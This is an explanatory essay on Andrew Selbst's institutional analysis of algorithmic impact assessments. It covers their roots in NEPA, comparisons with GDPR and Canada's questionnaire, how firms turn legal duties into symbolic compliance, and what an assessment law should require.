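# Andrew Selbst's institutional view of algorithmic impact assessments

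## What is an algorithmic impact assessment, and what gap was it meant to fill?

*An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021) is an article by UCLA law professor Andrew Selbst about laws that would require companies to investigate an algorithm's possible harms before using it. Such laws aim to improve the design of algorithms and to create records from which regulators and the public can learn. Selbst expects companies to weaken the first aim because they carry out the investigations themselves and want to protect profits and avoid lawsuits. He argues that the second aim can justify the law even if many companies comply poorly.

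In an algorithmic impact assessment, or AIA, a developer tries to anticipate the harms a system could do and tests for them before the system goes into use. The developer then publishes the findings or reports them to a regulator. Selbst identifies two goals for a law requiring these assessments. The design goal is to make the people who build a system think about its social effects while it is still easy to change. The policy-learning goal is to produce a record of what the developers decided, what they tested and why, so that others can hold them to account and legislators can later write better rules.

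Selbst thinks impact assessments are most useful when a project's effects on society are unknown and hard to measure, when the people building it are the ones who could estimate those effects but have too little reason to, and when the public has no other way to find out. He writes that with algorithms, "we are now in exactly such a situation". He calls algorithmic impact assessments (AIAs) "an achievable second-best approach" and grants that facial recognition may need tougher rules immediately. He also takes seriously the worry that "reformers may get only one bite at the apple", in which case a stopgap law would be a mistake. He replies that anyone writing tougher rules today, without the information AIAs would produce, would be "operating partly in the dark".

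### From environmental law to algorithms

The idea comes from the U.S. Congress's *National Environmental Policy Act of 1969*, known as NEPA. Under it, a federal agency that proposes a major action with significant effects on the environment must attach a "detailed statement" to the proposal. As the text now stands, the statement has to cover:

- the reasonably foreseeable effects of the action, and the harms that nobody could avoid if it went ahead;
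- a reasonable range of alternatives, including doing nothing;
- the relation between short-term use of the environment and its long-term productivity;
- any federal resources that the project would commit irreversibly.

The qualifiers "reasonably foreseeable" and "reasonable range" are recent. The original clause, which the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) reproduces in its guide to the *National Environmental Policy Act*, required agencies to report the environmental impact and the alternatives, without either qualifier. Both versions require an agency to investigate and to show the public what it found, but neither requires it to choose the least harmful option.

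Congress wrote the duty to assess environmental impacts for government, but courts applied it to any project that needs federal money or a federal permit, so private companies have been doing impact assessments for about as long as agencies have. Legislators and scholars then extended the technique to privacy, human rights, criminal sentencing and police technology. Selbst proposed "algorithmic impact statements" for predictive policing in a 2017 article. A year later the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the social effects of AI, published a fuller scheme. In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, Reisman, Schultz and colleagues (2018) wanted public agencies to disclose the automated systems they use or plan to use, assess them for bias and other harms before acquiring them, take public comments, and let outside researchers examine them. They thought environmental statements had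 made agencies more sensitive to environmental values and had informed the public, though they conceded that the statements had by no means solved environmental degradation. In *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments*, Moss, Metcalf and colleagues (2021) saw algorithmic impact assessment gaining ground with both policy makers and company boards, and cited these two proposals for the idea.

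AI Now wrote its proposal for public agencies. Selbst's 2021 article covers only private firms, because he thinks assessment by government needs a separate discussion. The difference matters because an agency under the AI Now scheme is often judging a system that someone else built and that it can still decline to buy, while a firm under an AIA law is judging its own product.

NEPA has weakened since Selbst wrote. In May 2025 the Supreme Court held that agencies are due "substantial judicial deference" on what information belongs in an environmental impact statement. Several agencies have since adopted procedures that limit public comment and make publishing a draft optional, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program. The White House's Council on Environmental Quality withdrew its NEPA regulations through an interim rule in February 2025 and a final one in January 2026.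 The NEPA model Selbst describes is therefore older and more demanding than the practice federal agencies now follow.

### The models Selbst compares

Reports in the NEPA style are the most ambitious. They can run to hundreds of pages because the developer has to answer open-ended questions about how it arrived at the design, including which alternatives it considered and rejected. The developer publishes a draft, takes comments, and responds to them in a final version.

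In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to carry out a data protection impact assessment whenever their processing of personal data is likely to put people's rights at high risk. The legal scholars Margot Kaminski and Gianclaudio Malgieri have argued that this duty, read together with the rest of the regulation, already amounts to an AIA. Selbst notes that, unlike the NEPA model, the GDPR does not explicitly require companies to describe rejected alternatives, although a company that lists all its measures against harm may end up describing them. He also notes that companies need not publish anything and instead work with the data protection authority. Reisman and colleagues had criticized the European assessment for not being public and for having no built-in review by outside researchers.

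Canada's federal government has its agencies fill in a questionnaire of around sixty questions, most of them multiple choice.

Some impact assessments are voluntary. Companies have long done "social impact assessments" of their projects, and in 2016 a group of researchers on AI fairness published a version for algorithms, with questions for developers to answer at the design stage, before launch and after launch. Human rights assessments are similar. Selbst's example is Facebook, which agreed to assess its part in the violence in Myanmar only after the harm was done. He regards the result as closer to public relations than to scrutiny. He accepts that a voluntary assessment can contain everything a mandatory one would, but he does not think society can rely on firms to volunteer.

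Some scholars hold that only audits can restrain companies. Selbst chooses not to draw a line between audits and algorithmic impact assessments (AIAs), because people use "audit" for at least three activities: ticking off a list of best practices, testing how a system's outputs change with its inputs (as fair-housing investigators test landlords), and conducting long, intrusive examinations, as financial regulators do. Only some of these closely resemble an impact assessment, so he classifies audits by function. An audit counts as an AIA for his purposes, whatever its name, if it starts early, includes open-ended questions for developers and makes them answerable for the results. This is sensible, but it means his conclusions have little bearing on audits that only measure outputs after launch.

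### Three harms and the missing facts

People harmed by an algorithm can already sue, at least in theory. Selbst works through three cases in which they would often lose because nobody outside the firm knows how the developers made their choices.

The first is a biased hiring model. The developer must define a good employee by something the model can predict, such as sales figures, length of service or performance review scores. Each choice is defensible, and each favours a different mix of people. The choice of training data also affects who is favoured, and the reviews themselves may be biased. In the United States, a rejected applicant could sue under Title VII, the federal law against discrimination at work, on a theory called disparate impact. The applicant shows that the model disproportionately excludes a protected group, and the employer answers that it serves a legitimate business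 need. The applicant can still win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refused to use.

Selbst argues that this test, though nominally about effects, is in practice about fault, because its later steps depend on whether the employer can fairly be blamed. An employer whose model discriminates less than traditional interviews did will probably win, unless the applicant can show that a better model was achievable. That depends on whether the developer tried other prediction targets, whether another dataset was available and at what cost, and, if the employer bought the tool ready-made, whether it tested any rivals. No regulation gives firms a reason to run those tests or record the answers, both of which an AIA would require. Even with a complete record, a court would still have to decide which choices were wrongful, and Selbst expects judges to be reluctant to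 call an employer a discriminator when its model improves on what came before. This is part of his case for the design goal, since a firm can reduce a disparity without anyone first proving that it was to blame.

In the second case, a lender's model rejects an applicant without producing a usable reason. The applicant cannot tell what to change before applying again, or whether there are grounds to contest the decision. Selbst also considers it an injury to a person's dignity to have their fate decided without reasons. A legal right to an explanation is of limited help because many different explanations would satisfy it. If the lender must name the most important factor, that could mean the one easiest to change, which would help the applicant get a loan next time, or the one that weighed most, which would justify the refusal. The easiest factor to change also varies, since one person may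 find it easier to raise their income and another to stay longer in the same job. An AIA would record why the lender chose one kind of explanation over another, though it would not give the applicant an explanation. Without that record, a regulator can hardly judge whether the lender's explanations are adequate.

The third case, an unsafe medical tool, involves a hypothetical cancer that a reasonable doctor would always catch but that doctors in fact miss 20% of the time. Among a thousand patients with this cancer, doctors miss 200, and all 200 have a malpractice claim because every miss is negligent. A hospital then brings in an AI that misses 15% and gives the doctor no hint of when it is wrong. It misses the cancer in 150 patients, 50 fewer than before. No court is likely to call the hospital negligent for using a tool that saves lives, or the doctor for following it, so those 150 patients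 may have no negligence claim at all.

A patient would fare little better suing the manufacturer. A product defect claim requires a defect, and a tool that is right in 90% of cases (another of Selbst's figures) is working as designed when it gets the other 10% wrong. The patient would have to argue that he was not supposed to be among the 10%, which makes no sense.

Documentation of where the tool fails could change this. Suppose Selbst's total of 150 misses is split as follows, using invented figures. The tool misses 80 of 800 ordinary patients (10%) and 70 of 200 patients who also have a second condition that makes the tool less accurate (35%). Doctors miss 20% in both groups. If the developer had tested for this and told the hospital, doctors could use the tool for the first group and rely on their own reading for the second, and the misses would fall from 150 to 120. The 40 patients whom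 doctors then missed in the second group would have an ordinary malpractice claim, and so might a patient whose doctor followed the tool despite the warning. The 80 in the first group would still have no claim, so documentation would narrow the gap in liability but not close it. If the tool's errors had no pattern, the developer would have no warning to write.

Medicine is also the field where firms are most likely to have to test before launch even without an AIA law. The Food and Drug Administration already reviews medical devices before they reach the market, and in January 2021 it published a plan for adapting that review to AI. Selbst acknowledges this and suggests that an AIA law could borrow from the agency's process.

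### Courts and design choices

Records of design choices are of little use in a lawsuit if the judge treats the technology as a black box. Selbst and two computer scientists at Brown University, Venkatasubramanian and Kumar, address this problem in *Deconstructing Design Decisions* (2024). They start from abstraction, the programmer's habit of defining a component by its inputs, its outputs and the relation between them, so that people can use it without knowing how it works inside. This definition also divides responsibility, leaving the developer to deal with problems inside the component and the user to deal with those outside it.

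In a medical example from Selbst and colleagues, a developer trains a tumour-detection tool on evenly lit images, a hospital uses it on an image taken with a bright light in the room, and the tool misses a cancer. If the developer defined the input as "evenly lit images", the hospital was responsible for the lighting. If the developer defined it simply as "images", the doctor can say she had no reason to worry about the lighting. The developer chose the definition earlier, for engineering or sales reasons, and a court that accepts it unknowingly lets the developer decide who was responsible. Selbst and colleagues want the court to consider that question itself, for instance by asking whether hospitals could take better pictures more cheaply than developers could allow for every kind of light. They accept that the doctor may still have acted reasonably.

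Selbst and colleagues treat the hiring case the same way. An employer that bought its model off the shelf will say it could only take the product or leave it, and the applicant must then find a fairer competing product, which may not exist. But suppose a vendor sold one version for Los Angeles and another for Salt Lake City, and a Los Angeles company bought the Salt Lake City version because it was cheaper. A court would want evidence that the two versions were interchangeable. Selbst and colleagues think a court could likewise require an employer to show that a model built without regard to local demographics was sensible to use.

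Judges already examine design closely in product liability and some copyright disputes, so the authors do not think competence is the obstacle. They admit that much of the information may be hard to find and, citing Selbst's AIA article, call on developers to document their choices and reasons. They hope that courts' questions about design will push designers towards openness, because openness would lower the cost of litigation. In the AIA article, Selbst is less hopeful about how fear of a lawsuit affects firms, since they have reason to write less down when their records can help a plaintiff.

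## Why did Selbst expect firms to weaken the duty, and what did he think would survive?

A company carrying out an AIA decides what to test and how much of the result to write down, and it knows that someone may later use the document in a lawsuit. Selbst does not think a legislature can remove this discretion by writing the law differently, because only the company has the data, the engineers and the history of the design, so the regulator needs its help.

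Selbst thought hiring independent assessors would make little difference, because the firms they assess would be paying them. An assessor known for being difficult would lose business.

Legal scholars call this approach collaborative governance, meaning regulation that relies on the knowledge and cooperation of the regulated firms, under public oversight. It grew out of complaints that centrally written rules were rigid and that the officials who wrote them lacked expertise. Both goals of an AIA law have precedents in this tradition. The design goal resembles "reflexive" regulation, which prescribes a procedure to make an organisation think about its conduct but lets it decide what to do. The policy-learning goal resembles experimentalism, in which many separate bodies try to solve a problem and a central authority compares their results and updates the rules.

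Firms still need an incentive to cooperate. If the law only fines them for failing to file, they will file, but the filings may be worthless. One alternative is a "penalty default", an automatic outcome unpleasant enough that firms cooperate to avoid it. The legal scholar Bradley Karkkainen reads NEPA this way. In his account, a full environmental statement is so expensive that agencies adopt practices regulators have already accepted, which lets them file a much shorter document. Selbst suggests that an AIA law could work the same way. It would reward better design, but firms that filed the shorter document would record little that regulators did not already know.

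### How a duty turns into paperwork

Companies balance a legal duty against their other aims, and in doing so they reshape the duty to suit the business. This is called legal managerialism. Selbst gives examples from other fields. The sociologist Lauren Edelman found that employers talk more readily about diversity than about discrimination, because diversity is easier to justify on business grounds. The privacy scholar Ari Waldman found that technology companies take data security more seriously than privacy, because security affects profits more clearly.

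Some scholars welcome this. Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan argue that companies take privacy more seriously once it is part of their ordinary risk analysis. Collaborative governance depends on something like this, since a firm is more likely to cooperate when it sees a business reason to. But Edelman argues that when the public aim and the business aim conflict, the business aim tends to win, and the law itself changes as a result. She calls this legal endogeneity. Firms give an ambiguous law its meaning, and courts then accept that meaning as compliance. In employment law, the cycle has six stages.

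1. Congress bans discrimination without spelling out what an employer must do to comply.
2. Lawyers and compliance staff present the ban to management as a risk of being sued.
3. The employer sets up visible structures, such as an anti-discrimination policy, a diversity office and an appeals process.
4. Managers run these structures for business ends, and the aim of equality fades.
5. The structures come to stand for compliance, and the employer points to them when someone complains.
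6. Judges accept them as evidence that the employer obeyed the law, and eventually as a guide to what the law requires.

Nobody in this story has to act in bad faith. The employer may sincerely believe that its diversity office is what Congress wanted.

Selbst thinks an AIA law would be vulnerable from the start because it has to be somewhat vague. Legislators want firms to use their own expertise, so they cannot specify every test. He adds that advocates of voluntary impact assessments already promote them as a way to save money and avoid embarrassment, and that practitioners describe assessments written only to meet a regulator's minimum expectations.

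He sees nearly the same cycle in corporate AI ethics. Investors pressed the employees in charge of ethics at technology companies to treat it as a way of avoiding losses. Companies then produced checklists, appointed ethics officers and set up oversight boards. Moral questions about what a company should build became technical questions about how to build it, some of which the company could answer with a new product. Finally, companies used their ethics programmes to defend their reputations. The parallel is incomplete, since these programmes were voluntary and no court deferred to them. Companies also have more freedom to weaken rules they write themselves than rules set by statute.

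Privacy law is a closer test because it put technology companies under a legal duty. Waldman (2020), in *Privacy Law's False Promise*, drew on interviews with engineers, privacy staff and software vendors, along with product demonstrations and industry literature. He found every stage of Edelman's cycle. Axios' *The privacy smokescreen* (2019) lists impact assessments, privacy policies, training and audits among the things Waldman regards as substitutes for real protection. He called them "window dressing". This kind of evidence shows how a duty weakens better than it shows how often that happens, so it supports Selbst's expectation that many firms will comply badly but doesn't establish what share will.

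### Firms that do more than the law requires

Some firms do more than the law requires. Selbst's examples include pulp mills that spent heavily on reducing foul smells, and Apple's decision to make apps ask permission before tracking people. A firm may do this to get a head start on regulation it expects, or to improve its reputation. People inside the firm matter too. Edelman herself grants that compliance staff who are committed to a law's ideals can make otherwise symbolic structures work, and research has found that individual enthusiasts drive much of the AI fairness work inside companies.

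Selbst also relies on a study of environmental performance in trucking by Dorothy Thornton, Robert Kagan and Neil Gunningham, who concluded that social pressure is likely to do little in a highly competitive industry without regulation. Companies with large fleets, well-known names and reputations to lose were more likely to go beyond the law. Selbst infers that firms fighting for survival weigh costs coldly, while firms under less pressure have room to behave better. For AI, this is encouraging about a company like Google, but much less so about a small vendor whose screening software rejects job applicants who have never heard of the vendor.

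Selbst uses institutional isomorphism, the tendency of organisations in one field to grow alike, to explain how a few good firms could lead to a better industry. The sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell argued in 1983 that firms start out different and converge for reasons that have little to do with efficiency. They described three mechanisms. Coercive isomorphism comes from outside pressure, such as a law that applies to everyone. Mimetic isomorphism occurs when firms copy a practice that has caught on because it makes them look legitimate. Normative isomorphism works through professions, as firms hire people with the same training and the same idea of good work.

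Edelman and Waldman think these mechanisms spread hollow compliance. Waldman watched privacy professionals swap protocols at industry conferences. Selbst thinks this outcome is likely but not inevitable. If leading companies write honest assessments and are rewarded with, say, public goodwill or an easier relationship with regulators, others may copy them instead of inventing ways to cheat. Engineers may come to look down on colleagues who do not care. He cites a study of American health care by Denise Anthony and colleagues, who found that imitation could lead to voluntary compliance where coercion did not.

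DiMaggio and Powell's theory explains why firms become similar, but it doesn't explain whether they become better. There is some reason to fear they will become worse, because a rival can copy the format of an assessment in an afternoon, while the testing behind it takes months and is mostly invisible from outside. If firms file their assessments confidentially, which Selbst would allow, rivals cannot see the document, and good practice has to spread through conferences and job changes.

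Selbst's hope in insiders is fragile too. In "Power, Practice, and Performance", a chapter of his book *Industry Unbound*, Waldman (2021) describes companies that weaken their privacy offices and train employees to understand privacy in ways that suit the business. Selbst recognises that leaders can change course quickly, and alludes to Google, which by his account fired the heads of its AI ethics team within three months on an arguably thin pretext. He acknowledges that it is hard to know how often firms do more than compliance requires, and that his hope may be unwarranted.

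### Why the two goals part

The design goal suffers with each firm that complies badly, because a competitor's testing does not make a careless firm's hiring model fairer. Selbst therefore expects the goal to succeed only in firms that feel a duty to society and want to do more than comply.

Selbst thinks the policy-learning goal can still be met without honest reports from every firm. Anti-discrimination law exists mainly to vindicate individuals, so its success is the sum of the cases in which it prevents or repairs harm. An AIA does not vindicate any individual right. Regulators can learn from a failed attempt to fix a biased model as well as from a successful one. Once enough companies have reported honestly, further reports from similar companies with similar problems add little.

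Suppose 100 firms sell hiring models, and 40 of the models have a serious flaw that the regulator does not know about. All 100 firms file assessments, but only 30 of the assessments are candid. The other 70 are boilerplate, and the regulator can tell the difference.

| | Candid firms are typical | Candid firms are the most careful |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed models among the 30 candid firms | 12 | 3 |
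| Flawed models among the other 70 | 28 | 37 |
| Regulator's estimate for all 100, from the candid records | 40 | 10 |
| True number | 40 | 40 |

If the candid firms are typical, Selbst is right. The regulator has a correct estimate and 12 honest accounts of how the flaw arose. Even a rarer flaw, present in only 10 of the 100 models, has about a 98% chance of appearing in at least one of 30 randomly chosen records, assuming that candid firms find and report their flaws. Doubling the number of candid firms to 60 would raise that chance to nearly 100%, a small gain for a large enforcement effort.

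If the candid firms are the most careful, the regulator will think the problem is a quarter of its real size. It may also miss some problems completely. If a flaw comes from skipping a test that every careful firm runs, it will appear in none of the 30 records, and adding records from other careful firms will not reveal it. The regulator would still learn which tests are practical, what they cost and which fixes work. That information is useful for writing rules. It could also help show that a fairer model was achievable, a point on which rejected applicants' lawsuits often fail. But the regulator would not learn how common a harm is or where to send inspectors.

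Selbst's account makes the less favourable case more likely. He expects candour from firms with a sense of social obligation, committed staff and reputations to protect, and those firms probably also build better models. His point about diminishing returns depends on the companies being similar, so it applies within a group of similar firms but not across the whole industry. His claim that the policy-learning goal can make the law worthwhile "regardless of organizations' motivations" goes too far, because motivation affects which firms tell the regulator anything.

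The regulator could correct for this by examining some of the other firms itself. If it picked 10 of the 70 at random, it would expect to find about five flawed models and would realise that its estimate was far too low. But those firms are the least willing to cooperate, so policy learning needs some compulsion. Jodi Short and Michael Toffel, whose work Selbst cites, argue that self-regulation needs close government surveillance to be more than symbolic. Selbst would emphasise encouraging leaders and worry less about policing each firm.

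### Records that help the other side

Fear of lawsuits affects what even a fairly honest firm writes. Selbst justifies AIAs partly by saying their records would help injured people sue, but that prospect also gives firms a reason to undermine AIAs. His abstract names liability avoidance as one of the motives that will lead them to do so.

Suppose a vendor compares two hiring models and finds that one is slightly less accurate but rejects far fewer women. If the vendor records this and sells the more accurate model anyway, it has documented the less discriminatory alternative that a plaintiff needs. The vendor can avoid creating this evidence by never building the fairer model. A law could require a comparison, but the vendor would usually choose the models, and it could pick a weak alternative to the one it wants to sell.

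Some firms will want a thorough record. An employer that tried five alternatives and found none fairer, for example, would be glad to show a judge the results. This makes each assessment selective, because firms fully document the tests that make them look reasonable and describe the awkward ones vaguely or not at all.

Selbst expects firms to write more vaguely the more they have to publish, to protect themselves from competitors and public scrutiny. He is therefore willing to consider confidential reporting, with the regulator distilling what it learns into public reports. Those reports would help policymakers learn, but they would do less for the injured applicant, who needs the details of one firm's decision. If plaintiffs could still get the original documents through a court order, firms would keep writing with a lawsuit in mind. Legislators could instead offer a safe harbour, meaning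 legal protection for firms that document honestly, but Selbst warns that safe harbours can grant too much immunity too easily.

Selbst does not settle how a single document can serve both purposes. His claim that policy learning survives is most convincing for information with little legal risk, such as why a better dataset was unavailable or which tests engineers found useless, and least convincing for evidence that a firm knew of a harm and went ahead.

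### The case against starting with AIAs

The legal scholar Julie Cohen makes a broader criticism than Edelman. She sees managerialism as an ideology that has spread well beyond companies, and she points to courts that now value efficient dispute resolution over justice. On this view, collaborative governance is compromised before any firm implements it, because it accepts from the start that market aims come first. Selbst admits that the strong form of her argument would mean giving up on AIAs. He replies that legislators can refuse to put market aims first by writing some minimum substantive standards into the law, even where these cost firms money.

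Selbst reasons that firms can bend a duty only where its wording leaves them room. Waldman's research suggests that clear wording isn't always enough. The privacy rules that were clear mostly specified process, and software could generate the required paper trail. Waldman told the privacy scholar Daniel Solove in an interview that technology companies are "really good at neutering process into check-box compliance". Firms can weaken a precise duty to complete a form as easily as a vague duty to be fair, so the wording has to be clear about results.

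Waldman's later work is harder for Selbst to answer. In *Privacy, Practice, and Performance* (2022), which Selbst cites in draft, Waldman argues that compliance routines shape what people think the law is. He argues that staff who spend their days completing privacy impact assessments come to believe that completing them is privacy law, and that legislators come to believe it too. As evidence, he cites eleven bills in Congress, plus thirty-nine bills and two ballot initiatives in the states, most of which combine individual rights with internal compliance in much the same way. He also argues that regulators who partner with industry come to depend on its expertise, so they can no longer step in when cooperation fails.

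This bears on the objection that reformers may get only one chance to legislate. The simplest version is a political prediction that Congress will move on once it has passed something on algorithms. Waldman gives a reason to think that the first law could also narrow the second, because by then everyone would think of regulating algorithms as filing assessments. The similarity of the privacy bills is some evidence of this. Legislators copying Europe or California would also have produced similar bills, but Waldman considers that explanation incomplete.

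Two of the sceptics, Cohen and Waldman (2023), write in their *Introduction* to a journal issue on regulatory managerialism that a return to older regulatory models is unrealistic, because regulators designed those tools for the harms of an industrial economy. In the same issue, Jodi Short argued that business techniques often lose their effectiveness when regulators adopt them, according to The Regulatory Review's *Against Regulatory Gaslighting* (2024). Waldman's proposals include penalties, stronger public institutions, unions, and a place in rule-making for marginalised people. He describes these as first steps, so he and Selbst disagree largely about which step to take first.

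Selbst concedes that AIAs are second best, that they could be a mistake if reformers get only one attempt, and that they may fail with a company acting in bad faith. He imagines one like Clearview AI, which sold facial recognition to police departments and tried to operate in secret. Such a company may know its product is harmful and see its competitors' scruples as a business advantage, and making it write an assessment will not change its plans. He defends AIAs by arguing that they aim at less than direct regulation does, so they can still be useful when firms partly frustrate them.

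The history of NEPA offers some support to both sides. Within three years of passing it, Congress also passed the Clean Air Act of 1970 and the Clean Water Act of 1972, which put real limits on pollution, so a procedural law need not exhaust political support for stricter ones. But Congress did not wait for years of impact statements before passing those laws.

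## What should an assessment law require on this view, and what do critics dispute?

Selbst thinks a useful algorithmic impact assessment law needs to require early assessment, open-ended questions and some form of accountability. He also wants the law to set minimum substantive standards, meaning concrete outcomes that firms must achieve, because he expects firms to interpret vaguer requirements in their own favor.

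Most critics of these features were writing about AIAs in general. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (Metcalf, Moss and colleagues, 2021) is dated September 2020, before Selbst's article came out, and he cites and answers it. A blog post responds directly to Selbst's article, mainly to explain why it matters. The post argues that evaluators who care about equity should study algorithms, because algorithms process the poor while rich people get personal attention.

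### Early timing

Selbst argues that the policy-learning goal depends on early assessment as much as the design goal does. The design choices in a complex system interact, and once the system is running, nobody can tell which ones caused a bad result unless the developers recorded their choices and reasons. He therefore wants the assessment finished before launch, a requirement that Facebook's Myanmar assessment would not meet.

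Some of a system's effects appear only once people use it. Moss and colleagues point out that an assessment before launch relies on earlier uses and test results, while a later one can trace actual consequences. In one of Selbst's own examples, researchers at Duke University's hospital studied a system that warns staff about sepsis, a dangerous condition that develops quickly. Staff tended to defer to the system at first, then grew more comfortable with it and developed new expertise in using it. The developers could not have measured these changes before launch. Selbst wants oversight to continue over time, but he says much less about what firms should report after launch than before it.

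### Open-ended questions and Canada's alternative

Canada's AIA is an example of what Selbst wants to avoid. When he wrote, officials answered about 60 mostly closed questions, and their answers earned points. The total determined which of four impact levels the system was assigned, and higher levels carried stricter safeguards. On data, officials stated whether the system used personal information, whether it drew on several sources, and what kind of body controlled the data.

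Selbst would instead have developers describe all their training data, including where it came from, who controls it, why they chose it and what effects they expect from that choice. He compares the two approaches using a biased hiring model. If the developer answers that the model uses personal data and a single source, the regulator cannot tell whether the personal data reduced or worsened the bias. It also cannot tell whether the developer used one source because no other existed or because the others cost too much. An open answer would include the developer's reason for using one source.

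Closed questions also miss any harm their drafters did not think of. Selbst cites a satire by Os Keyes, Jevan Hutson and Meredith Durbin, who applied standard checks for fairness, accountability and transparency to an algorithm that chooses which old people to turn into food. Making the choice less biased would not make the project acceptable. Selbst concludes that a closed questionnaire can get designers to think about harms early but fails completely at policy learning.

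That is slightly overstated, because officials can revise a questionnaire as they learn. According to the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* (2024), the Canadian team has repeatedly updated its requirements and scoring. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* now has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. The questions cover why officials are automating a decision, whom they consulted and how they will address any concerns.

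The scoring still has some of the weaknesses Selbst identified. The maximum risk score is 169, and a project that earns at least 80% of the 77 mitigation points gets 15% off its risk score. A project with 90 risk points, or 53% of the maximum, is at Level III (high impact). If it earns 62 mitigation points, its score falls to 76.5, or 45%, and it drops to Level II (moderate impact). With 61 mitigation points, it would stay at Level III. Officials who don't know an answer must choose the lowest-scoring option, so not knowing about a risk lowers the risk score. In an open-ended assessment, the regulator would learn something from an admission that nobody had checked.

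Few completed assessments are public. An early count in The Logic's *Federal rules on AI too narrow and risk damaging public trust* found two systems that had gone through the process. The Conversation's *The federal government's proposed AI legislation misses the mark on protecting Canadians* later put the number published at 18. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 entries in the government's first register of AI systems, released in November 2025, and noted few completed AIAs. It also cited a separate count in which only 4% of 303 automated tools had a public government assessment.

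These figures do not give a compliance rate, because many of the systems may not need an assessment. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* limits the duty to systems that make or support decisions that could affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. The register is much broader. According to the Government of Canada's *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (2025), it includes systems that departments are only exploring. Das and colleagues also found that about 86% of its entries were for use by government employees. Some assessments may also not have been due yet. *SCITUS* (2026), a proposal for adapting American guidance on AI risk to Canada, gives 24 June 2026 as the deadline for existing systems, which is after all of these counts were made.

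Even with those allowances, the Canadian experience is discouraging for Selbst's scheme. An open-ended assessment takes more work than a questionnaire, and a private firm risks more than a government department by writing a candid one.

### What a useful record would contain

Selbst takes his best example of a useful record from Samir Passi and Solon Barocas, who spent six months studying a data science team at a car-finance firm. The firm sold car dealers "leads", meaning the details of people who might buy a car on credit. The team's aim changed as it ran into things it could not easily define or measure:

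1. The firm wanted to keep more of its dealers as customers.
2. The team thought better leads would keep them, so it set out to improve the leads.
3. Because a good lead for one dealer might be a poor one for another, the team tried to match leads to dealers.
4. It settled on whether a buyer could get financing as the test of a good match, and linked this to the buyer's credit score.
5. The team had credit scores only in 50-point ranges, and its sources used different, overlapping ranges. It therefore chose to predict whether a score was above or below 500.

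A form that recorded only the last step would describe a credit-score model but omit that the firm had started out trying to please dealers and that it used the cut-off of 500 to work around poor data. A regulator who saw the whole sequence could ask whether better data was available at a reasonable price and what happened to buyers just below the cut-off. Selbst wants an AIA to contain enough for someone else to reconstruct the team's choices, but he does not say whether those choices were right.

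Engineers will resist writing all this down if they have to keep interrupting their work. Michael Madaio and colleagues designed a checklist for AI fairness with people who do this work in companies. They found, as researchers had in aviation and medicine, that people use checklists far more when reporting falls at a natural break, or "pause point". In the published abstract of his article, Selbst recommends that regulators learn where these breaks are, so that they know "at which points firms can export information". Madaio's checklist would suit an AIA well because many of its items need a written answer, such as who a system will affect and how each group will benefit.

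Waiting for a pause point can conflict with documenting decisions early. In the car-finance case, a convenient break might have come only after the team had settled on 500. By then the engineers would have been explaining a past decision and might have forgotten the alternatives. A regulator could ask for a short note whenever the team changes what the model predicts, and a fuller account at the next break.

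Firms could also reuse documents that engineers already understand. Selbst discusses datasheets, which Timnit Gebru and colleagues adapted from the electronics industry. A datasheet describes why someone created a dataset, what it contains and how they cleaned it. Model cards, proposed by Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, describe a trained model's intended uses and how well it performs for different groups, including combined groups such as older women. A developer asked to justify a dataset could cite the datasheet, and the regulator could check whether the people in the data resembled those the model would be used on.

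Neither document replaces an AIA. A model card can report that a model works less well for older women without explaining why the firm sold it anyway. Selbst also warns that once a standard form is in place, people test for what is on it and stop noticing what it leaves out, so he wants AIAs to keep open-ended questions.

### Who decides what counts as an impact?

Open-ended questions let firms choose which effects to discuss. Metcalf and colleagues object that institutions construct "impacts" to evaluate projects, and that these may differ from the harms people experience. They see a risk that firms will choose measures that make sense inside the organisation but are too far removed from those harms. A lender, for example, could report the difference in approval rates between two groups but leave out what happened to the families it refused.

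Selbst accepts much of this. He thinks legislators or regulators, informed by the public, should specify which kinds of harm count, not the firms themselves. This answers who has the authority to decide, but the problem Metcalf and colleagues describe remains, because a regulator can also choose a measure that is easy to check and misses what matters to the people affected.

### Minimum standards and incentives

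The history of NEPA explains why Selbst wants the law to require some outcomes as well as a process. Congress gave the Act ambitious environmental goals but stated them in general terms. In *Strycker's Bay Neighborhood Council v. Karlen* (1980), the Supreme Court read the Act as essentially procedural and reversed a lower court that had given environmental concerns decisive weight.

The Court worried that judges would substitute their own judgement for the agency's. Selbst replies that this happens only when the goal is vague enough to need judgement. For example, a judge would have to decide what fairness means if the law required a hiring model to be "fair", but could simply check the numbers if it banned any model that selects women at less than 80% of the rate for men. A precise rule is also cheaper to enforce.

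Selbst acknowledges that precise rules may lead firms to aim for the minimum and treat the regulator as an opponent, which would discourage the beyond-compliance behaviour he hopes for. Suppose a rule requires the selection rate for women to be at least four-fifths of the rate for men. If 100 men and 100 women apply and the model selects 50 men and 40 women, it exactly meets the threshold. The vendor then has no legal reason to raise the number of women to 48, even if it could do so cheaply.

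Legislators also need to know what to demand before they can set a minimum standard, and much of the case for AIAs is that legislators do not know enough yet. The first standards could therefore cover only harms that are already fairly well understood, such as unequal selection rates. Regulators would have to add more standards as they learned from the assessments.

Above the minimum, Selbst relies on incentives such as a penalty default, which here would require a firm to complete a full AIA unless it uses an already accepted design. A regulator usually has to decide to impose a fine, which antagonizes the firm. A penalty default applies automatically, so the regulator can instead offer the firm a way to avoid it. Selbst mentions other possible defaults, including the threat of stricter legislation and continued uncertainty about what the law requires. Regulators would need to withdraw their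 approval of a design when they learned that it caused harm. Otherwise, firms could use the shorter route to continue bad practices.

### Accountability without full publication

Selbst treats publication as one possible route to accountability. Drawing on Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford, he argues that information achieves little unless someone can use it to get a problem fixed. He would therefore accept private review by a regulator, as in Europe. This would encourage franker reports, protect trade secrets, and avoid the slow process of inviting and answering public comments.

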